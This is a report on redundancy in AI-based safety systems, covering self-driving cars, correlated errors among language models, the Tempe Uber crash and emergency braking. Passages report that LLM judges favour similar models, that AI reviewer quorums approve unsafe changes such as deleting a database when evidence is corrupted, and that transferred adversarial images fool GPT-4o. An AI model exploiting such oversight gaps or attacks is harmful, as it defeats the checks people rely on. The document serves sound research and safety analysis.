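Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), researchers at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, examined this strategy in detail in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They first estimated from German traffic statistics that it would take between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled images to prove directly that an AI perception system is much safer than human drivers. Even at the lower figure, labelling alone would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

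With two independent subsystems, the developer would need 52 million images instead of 1.5 trillion, and with three, 1.5 million. But if the failures of two subsystems had a correlation of 0.01, the developer would need 37 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as many images as the direct test, which supports Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure probabilities.

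They then trained small image-recognition networks to see how correlated failures are in practice. For the first experiments they used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which consists of small colour photographs of animals and machines. They trained networks in pairs and varied whether the two had the same training data, the same architecture and the same method of setting the initial weights. Architecture and initial weights barely mattered. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but also the accuracy:

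| | Same training data | Separate training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMNIST: correlation of failures | 0.71 | 0.57–0.58 |
| EMNIST: average accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| EMNIST: both networks wrong (calculated) | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR10: correlation of failures | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CIFAR10: average accuracy | 72% | 66% |
| CIFAR10: both networks wrong (calculated) | 22% | 26% |

The calculated rows follow from the formula for P(both fail). On the letters, the loss of accuracy cancelled out the benefit of the lower correlation. On the photographs, the loss outweighed the benefit, so the pair with less correlated failures performed worse.

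Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. Where the two networks were most uncertain, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. Where they were most confident, it was close to 1, so when one confident network was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Some of these images may have been mislabeled, in which case correct answers from both networks would be counted as errors. Comparing two such networks therefore reveals few of their confident errors, and confidence scores don't reveal those errors either.

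Next they tried to train networks to make different errors by penalising each network for giving weight to the other's wrong answers, increasing the penalty step by step. On the letters, this reduced the correlation from about 0.7 to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

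Different views of the same object helped much more. On 3D-MNIST, a collection of three-dimensional handwritten digits, five networks each saw the digit from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25. Individually, the networks were right 70% to 82% of the time, and combining all five raised this to 89%.

This agrees with Mobileye's reasoning that channels should have different sensors, but 0.25 is 25 times the correlation that already removes most of the saving in test data. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that, with the correlations they found, the data requirement would fall by a factor of ten at most. They also cautioned that their results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically and not just in viewpoint. Their networks failed on between 8% and 34% of images, and correlations measured at such high failure rates reveal little about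 failures that occur once in 77,000 hours. The experiments don't refute Mobileye's claim, but they show that separate development is not enough evidence for it.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Hundreds of language models have answered the same test questions, so researchers can compare many more of them than of other kinds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to err alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

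Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so they measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that a language model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it.

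Comparing two models' answers exposes their errors if they give different wrong answers, but not if they give the same one. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) draws this distinction for AI agents that vote on changes to a computer system. If the agents make different errors, the vote may fail to approve a good change, whereas if they make the same error, it approves a bad one.

On some tasks, separately trained models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had been independent and each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would have been right on 99.6%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of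 the 15 had the correct answer, but an arbiter had no means of telling which model was right.

Confidence is a poor guide here too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as each Claude model more often than expected by chance, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the three. On these shared errors, average confidence was about 0.85 out of 1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is small, but the Wuppertal networks showed the same pattern.

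For numerical answers, the loss from correlation has a simple formula. If *n* models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging their answers reduces the error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At the average of 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

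In many systems one model reviews another's answer instead of answering separately, which may be worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a model uses answers from another source. Among sources that are wrong equally often, a source does the most harm when its errors match the wrong answer that is already most plausible to the receiving model. A reviewer with weaknesses similar to the first model's is therefore more likely to accept an error than one whose mistakes are unrelated.

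### Choosing models that fail differently

If some combinations of models fail together less often than others, a developer could look for those combinations. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether ordinary text reveals which models share weaknesses. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured how much better a compression program could shrink the two models' answers together than separately. They then removed the part of this improvement that came only from the answers' length and the characters in them. What remains reflects how similarly the two models arrange their text.

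This measure predicted which pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning between their answers, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. It was weaker with two simpler compression programs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once Tieman and Markou controlled for the compression measure.

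Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible teams of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other teams whose individual models were equally accurate. Under majority vote, the diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. Selecting for diversity therefore removed about one error in ten. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse teams mainly declined to answer more often. The gain may be small because there was little diversity to select from. Although the models came from 20 providers, Tieman and Markou suspect that the models' training data and methods have converged.

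No choice of models helps if they all receive the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated three AI reviewers that decide whether to allow a risky change, such as deleting a database that appears to be unused. Two approvals are enough, and a fault has corrupted one source of evidence:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe changes approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
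| Three copies of one model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Three copies of one model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% |

He and Yu simulated their reviewers instead of running real language models. Each simulated reviewer accepts corrupted evidence with a probability fixed in advance, and if that probability is 90%, at least two of three reviewers accept it 97.2% of the time. The figures follow from the assumption that different models are about equally easy to mislead. A real second model might notice that a reading is out of date. But a reviewer cannot recover a fact that its evidence doesn't contain, and to that extent the simulation supports the same conclusion as the Wuppertal experiment with viewing angles, that separate sources of information help more than separate models.

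### Weaker partners

The findings of Kim and Goel and their colleagues suggest a use for simpler models. If the most capable models make the most similar mistakes, a less capable model might fail on different inputs, and it would then be worth using as a check despite its errors.

A plausible reason for the trend is that models stop making careless errors on easy questions as they improve, which leaves errors on questions that mislead nearly everyone. A stronger pair can still fail together less often, even though its errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 15%, while two strong models are each wrong on 10% and both wrong on 7%. When one strong model fails, the other also fails 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the weak models, but the strong pair has fewer than half as many joint failures.

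In practice, a strong model would be paired with a weaker one, and the evidence on small language models is only mildly encouraging. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines their rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59 on the main set of questions, and between 0.37 and 0.60 across four sets. These correlations are lower than the 0.77 for large models in forecasting, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Thirty answers from different small models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

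The Wuppertal data allow a more direct test. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks together with a very strong penalty for shared errors, one network stayed at 91% accuracy and the other four deteriorated to between 39% and 73%. The failures of the good network had a low correlation with those of the weak ones, which looks like the diversity that a developer wants. For two channels that fail with different probabilities *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

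P(both fail) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Dividing by *p* gives the probability that the partner fails when the main network does, and the remainder is the partner's coverage. The first row of the table is for two networks trained with almost no penalty, and the others are for the good network and its four weak partners:

| Partner's accuracy | Correlation of failures | Estimated coverage |
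| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 0.70 | 28% |
| 73% | 0.34 | 25% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 12% |
| 51% | 0.23 | 14% |
| 39% | 0.18 | 11% |

The weakest partner has by far the lowest correlation and also the lowest coverage. It would catch 39% of the good network's failures if it were independent, but it catches about 11%. The correlation is low mainly because the two networks fail at such different rates. The weak network is wrong 61% of the time, so it must fail on many inputs that the good network gets right, which lowers the correlation even if it also fails on nearly every input the good network gets wrong.

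The penalty, rather than simplicity, made these networks weak, so a deliberately simple model could do better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat low correlation as protection. A weak partner also raises the many false alarms calculated earlier for a method that errs once in 20 cases. Tieman and Markou's diverse teams, by contrast, were as accurate as the teams they outperformed. Lower capability alone is no reason to expect a partner to succeed where the main model fails.

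### Simple models that match complex ones

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that complex models often have no significant advantage over simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and medical history. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A few rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

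This result is not unusual. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, pointed out that many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that when the set of equally accurate models is large, it is likely to include a simple one.

For tasks like these, much of the difficulty with redundancy goes away because the developer can make the simple model the main component. People can read its rules and analyse what it will do for every input, which helps with assurance in a way that a second opaque model does not.

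The equally accurate simple model may offer less as a *partner* for a complex model. Suppose both models answer a yes/no question with error rate *e* and disagree on a share *d* of cases. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so both are wrong on *e* − *d*/2 of cases. If each is wrong on 30% and they disagree on 10%, both are wrong on 25%, and the simple model catches only a sixth of the complex model's errors. Such overlap is to be expected where outcomes depend partly on chance. Some defendants with every sign of low risk do offend again, and no model given only those signs can identify them. All the good models then share these errors, so their equal accuracy does not show whether they are independent.

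A single pixel in a camera image means nothing by itself, so there is no short list of features to write rules with. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain their decisions by showing similar parts of known images, but they still use a deep neural network to extract the features they compare. These classifiers are easier to inspect than an ordinary network, but they can have the same weaknesses in perception.

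### Inputs that someone has designed to cause failure

All the correlations so far are averages over ordinary inputs, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. Two models might fail together on one input in a billion, which would satisfy almost any reliability target. An attacker who can find or construct such an input can still make both models fail at will.

Finding an input that fools both models is easier than the small probability suggests, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures or different training data.

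Inputs altered to mislead a neural network can also mislead simpler models. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a deep neural network, then tested them on other kinds of model. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes/no tests, misread 79% of them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, misread only 8%. The choice of simple model therefore matters a great deal, and a model that people can easily understand, such as a decision tree, may still be easy to fool.

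The problem has persisted in much larger systems. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used openly available models to design altered images. More than 90% of their attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, although they could not see those models' internal workings. An attacker may therefore be able to fool two redundant models without access to either, by designing the attack on a similar model.

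A developer who wants redundancy against attack needs separate evidence for it, because measuring how often the two models fail together in normal use isn't enough. Sensors that work on different physical principles should make an attack harder, since one object has to mislead both at the same moment, but this also needs testing with inputs designed to mislead them.

### Retraining one half of a pair

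Even if a developer establishes that two channels cover for each other's failures, the evidence applies only to the versions tested. Developers retrain learned models often, and a new version that performs better on its own can cover fewer of the other channel's failures.

TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on the safety of self-driving vehicles, tested a neural network that classified internet communication sessions as clean or as attacks (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*). The researchers trained it on 40% of a data set of about a million sessions, then retrained it with another 40% added. Accuracy on the 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right. The researchers called these errors "regression faults",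 after the software engineer's term for a repair that breaks something else.

The 784 new errors make up less than half a percent of the test set. Going by the rounded accuracies, retraining cut the network's total errors from about 3,900 to 1,700, so nearly half of the remaining errors are new. If a second channel failed on exactly those 784 sessions, the network would have covered all of them before retraining. After retraining, both channels would fail on all 784, even though the network had improved overall and the second channel hadn't changed.

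Bloomfield and colleagues raise the possibility that retraining could remove a protection in a car that measures distances with both a camera network and lidar. The network could improve on average but stop recognising something that lidar also misses, so that neither would detect it. They did not test this on a vehicle, and the traffic experiment does not show how often it would happen. However, they found regression faults in groups of networks as well as in single ones.

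This possibility bears directly on an advantage Mobileye claims in its 2020 article *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, that it can validate later updates to each subsystem on a much smaller data set. Testing one subsystem by itself can show that its failure rate has fallen, but not whether its remaining or new failures coincide with those of the other subsystem. To find that out, the developer has to run the updated subsystem and the other one on the same inputs, paying particular attention to cases where the other is known to fail. Keeping the old version in service as a third channel would also catch the new errors. In the TIGARS data, though, the old and new versions would disagree about 3,800 times, and the old version would be wrong in some 3,000 of those cases.

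## Conventional braking and driving software beside learned software in cars

Automatic emergency braking, a simple system already in most new cars, could serve as a backup for self-driving software. It monitors the road ahead, usually with radar and a camera, and applies the brakes if a collision is close and the driver does not react. It would provide only partial redundancy because it mainly prevents the car from hitting something in front of it, and can't plan a route or read a traffic light. Such systems are not purely classical, since they usually use a learned model to recognise pedestrians in the camera image. But that model has a narrow task, and the rule for braking is a conventional calculation of the time left before impact.

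### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she was looking down.

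The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and it tracked her until the end. It failed to predict her path. The software gave each object one of four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its movement from the label and its previous positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, it discarded the previous positions and started again:

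| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
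| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people who intend to cross outside a crosswalk, although the operators routinely encountered such people.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not brake for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator during it. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would avoid the collision completely. Braking could no longer do that, so the software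 sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. They capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and limited its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Within these limits, braking from the moment the software registered the emergency would have reduced the car's speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph.

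A much simpler program could have kept the positions that Uber's software discarded, ignored the labels, and compared each position with the previous one. It would have found an object moving across the road towards the car's lane. It would also have reacted to many people who walk towards the road but stop at the kerb, so it would have needed a strict threshold. The unstable label was also a warning sign, of a kind that one of the monitors in Dario and colleagues' survey is designed to detect.

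### Why Volvo's own braking was inactive

The XC90 came with Volvo's emergency braking system, City Safety, which could brake for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It worked when a person drove the car and shut down automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

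Uber dealt with these conflicts by removing a channel and relying on the human operator instead. People are very poor at supervising automation, and the NTSB cites research showing that they are worse at detecting its failures when those failures are rare. A human backup therefore tends to become less reliable as the main system improves. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

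The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by deactivating Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities. Uber's emergency braking was weaker in some respects than Volvo's system.

### What Volvo's system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers varied the woman's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of the event. In 17 of them, the car slowed down enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

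This doesn't mean she had an 85% chance of escaping, because the 20 versions are not a random sample of what might have happened. In all of them she walks in a straight line at constant speed. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, although the woman was wearing dark clothes at night and appears in the recording from Uber's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. The car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

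Physical tests make the result more credible. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph.

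In the simulation, Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered the emergency, so Volvo's system would not have needed to recognise the danger much earlier than Uber's did. Much of its advantage came from being allowed to brake hard at once, even if that only reduced the force of the impact.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's emergency braking active. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority when both command emergency braking. Priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB report gives no further details. So within nine months, Uber had resolved the conflicts that had justified disabling Volvo's system.

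Uber also improved the main channel. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard to soften a collision as well as to avoid one. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also put two people back in each car.

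Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous at higher speeds, and other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving cars from behind in 25 of their 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash.

The test car hit something in only two of the 37 incidents. In one, it struck a bent post sticking into its lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Forward emergency braking could have done little about the rest. The Tempe crash was much worse than any of the 37, so a count of incidents understates the value of emergency braking, but it does show how much of driving such a system can't help with.

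### What emergency braking catches and misses

The largest body of evidence on emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US government. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It compares vehicles with and without the system, using crashes the system isn't designed to prevent to measure each group's exposure to traffic.

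Vehicles with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least moderate injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries, which can involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The pedestrian version reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). PARTS had data on which vehicles had the systems but not on whether they were switched on, so a system that is always active may do better.

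An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found a larger reduction. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that vehicles with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but that the system made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The PARTS figure of 8.5% may be lower partly because its data include cyclists, though the two studies also differ in their vehicles and methods.

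Tests of recent vehicles have exposed other weaknesses. The motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026-model cars at intersections. The cars avoided collisions in the standard scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path (Automotive Fleet, *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention*, 2026). In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings of cargo vans and heavy pickups, many of which performed badly. At least one vehicle got a good rating in each test, so the poor results reflect manufacturers' choices as much as the limits of the technology.

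As a backup for human drivers, emergency braking covers about half of collisions with the vehicle ahead and perhaps a tenth to a quarter of collisions with pedestrians. Its coverage for a self-driving system could be quite different and can't be inferred from these figures. Many people run into the car in front because they aren't looking, which has little to do with how hard the car is to detect. Driving software doesn't get distracted, so more of its failures are likely to involve things that are hard to perceive or predict, and emergency braking may have trouble with those too. PARTS found that braking for vehicles was less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces, and Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how such shared difficulty makes two channels fail together.

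### The American rule

Carmakers already fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new vehicles in the United States. In December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to do so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge did not specify how well the systems must work at high speed or in the dark, but a federal standard is meant to.

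The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. It requires all new light vehicles to have collision warning and automatic braking systems that respond to both vehicles and pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). It also includes two tests for false activation, so a carmaker can't pass by making the brakes oversensitive. The systems must intervene at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a court challenge to the standard, which was on hold in April 2026.

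Large carmakers currently have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give them until September 2031. The extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, although NHTSA's press release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA justified the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and the danger it poses, and proposed a procedure for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, and especially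 puzzling while the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also use automatic braking.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

The chip company NVIDIA has gone further than adding an emergency brake. Its driving software, DRIVE AV, contains two stacks, each a whole chain of software that leads from sensor data to driving decisions. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with this software, a learned "end-to-end" stack does the main driving. "End-to-end" means that training shapes the whole path from sensor data to decision, with few or no hand-written steps. A classical stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and keep the car within defined safety limits.

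The CLA's system is at level 2 of the usual six-level scale of driving automation, so a human driver must supervise it constantly and serves as a further backup. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz are also preparing a level 4 version of the larger S-Class, which would drive itself within set conditions without anyone ready to take over, and they plan to offer it as a robotaxi through Uber's network. According to Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, this car combines the two stacks with redundant computers and with cameras, radar and lidar. The classical stack matters much more in this car because no driver is present to correct a mistake that both stacks make.

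How much protection the classical stack gives depends on what it shares with the learned one. Mobileye separates its channels by sensor, whereas NVIDIA separates its stacks by how the software works. NVIDIA presents the sensors as part of one common platform and doesn't mention dividing them between the stacks, so the stacks probably share at least some sensors. It does not disclose in either announcement whether they also share learned perception. "Classical" may refer only to the planning, with rules that operate on a list of objects supplied by neural networks. If both stacks depend on the same network for that list, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. If, for example, 70% of the learned stack's dangerous failures came from objects that a shared network missed, the classical stack could cover at most 30% of the failures, however good its rules were. It could cover far more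 if it had its own way of detecting obstacles.

The announcements also do not describe the arbiter. In his keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an evaluator that lets the learned stack drive when it can handle the situation with confidence, and otherwise hands control to the simpler classical stack. NVIDIA does not appear to have published how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses, how often it switches, or whether the classical stack can intervene when the learned stack is confident.

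A switch based on confidence helps when the learned stack meets a situation it can't handle and its confidence falls accordingly. It does nothing about confident errors, which were the errors two networks were most likely to share in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. NVIDIA's statement that the classical stack keeps the car within safe limits suggests that this stack also checks every proposed manoeuvre, whatever the confidence. If so, the design is considerably stronger than the keynote outline implies, but the published material doesn't make clear whether it does.

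The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, and Soares adds that the organisation named it the best performer of 2025. These results are good evidence that the car protects people in crashes and avoids common kinds of collision. NVIDIA partly credits the car's active safety features, which include collision avoidance. But Euro NCAP tests how the whole car performs, and a car with one excellent channel could score just as well. To measure the redundancy, testers would have to make the learned stack fail in many different ways and record how often the classical stack prevented harm. They would also need many more runs than a test track allows, because 300 successful runs in a row show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about once in 100 runs.

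### The case for one learned system

Some developers believe that a second channel can make a car less safe. Tesla, the best-known of them, has replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks and relies on cameras without lidar or radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that extra kinds of sensor increase the risk, because the car can't determine which is right when they disagree. Uber and Volvo faced a version of this arbiter problem with their brakes.

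The argument gets stronger as the main system improves, because a weak backup then raises more false alarms for each error it catches. In the earlier example, a simple method much weaker than the AI it checked raised about 53 false alarms for every error it caught. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors and the simple method stays the same, that figure rises to about 526. A backup that was worth having in an early prototype could therefore do more harm than good in a mature product unless its developers improve it as well.

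The Tempe crash also provides an argument for learned systems. People wrote the rule that discarded an object's previous positions, and they failed to account for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. An end-to-end system trained on enough real traffic has no hand-written label between perception and prediction, and it may learn from examples that people cross the road anywhere. Even NVIDIA relies mainly on its learned stack, arguing that driving is full of rare and complex situations that predefined rules don't anticipate. But Uber's engineers could find and change the faulty rules, whereas they might never have located an equivalent fault in a neural network.

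Perhaps the best argument for a single system is that a large fleet can test it directly, so developers don't have to assume that two channels fail independently. A developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a system has no more fatal accidents per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 300 days.

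However, showing that a system is 100 times safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 82 years, and any retraining in that time could introduce new faults. Smaller test programmes prove very little. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which is only enough to claim with the same confidence that a fatal accident happens less than once in about 17,000 trips.

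A developer can also take the middle course that Uber took after the crash and keep an emergency brake active beside one main driving system. If the brake always overrides the main system when a collision is imminent, the car doesn't need a way to determine which of the two is right every time they disagree about traffic. The drawback is that the car will occasionally brake hard for no reason, which is easier to accept at 25 mph on a quiet street than at 70 mph on a motorway.

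## A geometric obstacle detector behind a neural network

An emergency brake protects a car only from obstacles it detects, and nobody can prove what a learned model will detect. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and their partners have designed an emergency brake whose detection abilities can be proved. A neural network drives the car, and a classical geometric algorithm checks whether the network has missed an obstacle. For a given lidar, the designers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance, and from that how fast the car may go.

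### The Simplex idea

The design is a form of Simplex, an architecture that the Illinois computer scientist Lui Sha invented to put a simple, verified controller behind a capable, unverified one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Engineers can prove that Bubble Sort, a simple but slow method, always sorts a list correctly. They can't prove the same of a faster, more complicated program, so they run the fast program first but allow it only to rearrange the items, so it can't lose or alter any. A short verified routine then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

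A program can quickly check whether a list is sorted, but it has no such check for whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is a weaker check of whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. The system rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to, and otherwise carries it out, even though it may be a poor one.

The Boeing 777 works on this principle. It has two different flight controllers, although Boeing decided against separately written versions of the same program. The normal controller is complex and was new with the 777. The secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

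According to Sha, engineers still have to prove that faults in a Simplex system's complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switch, that the simple component always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate.

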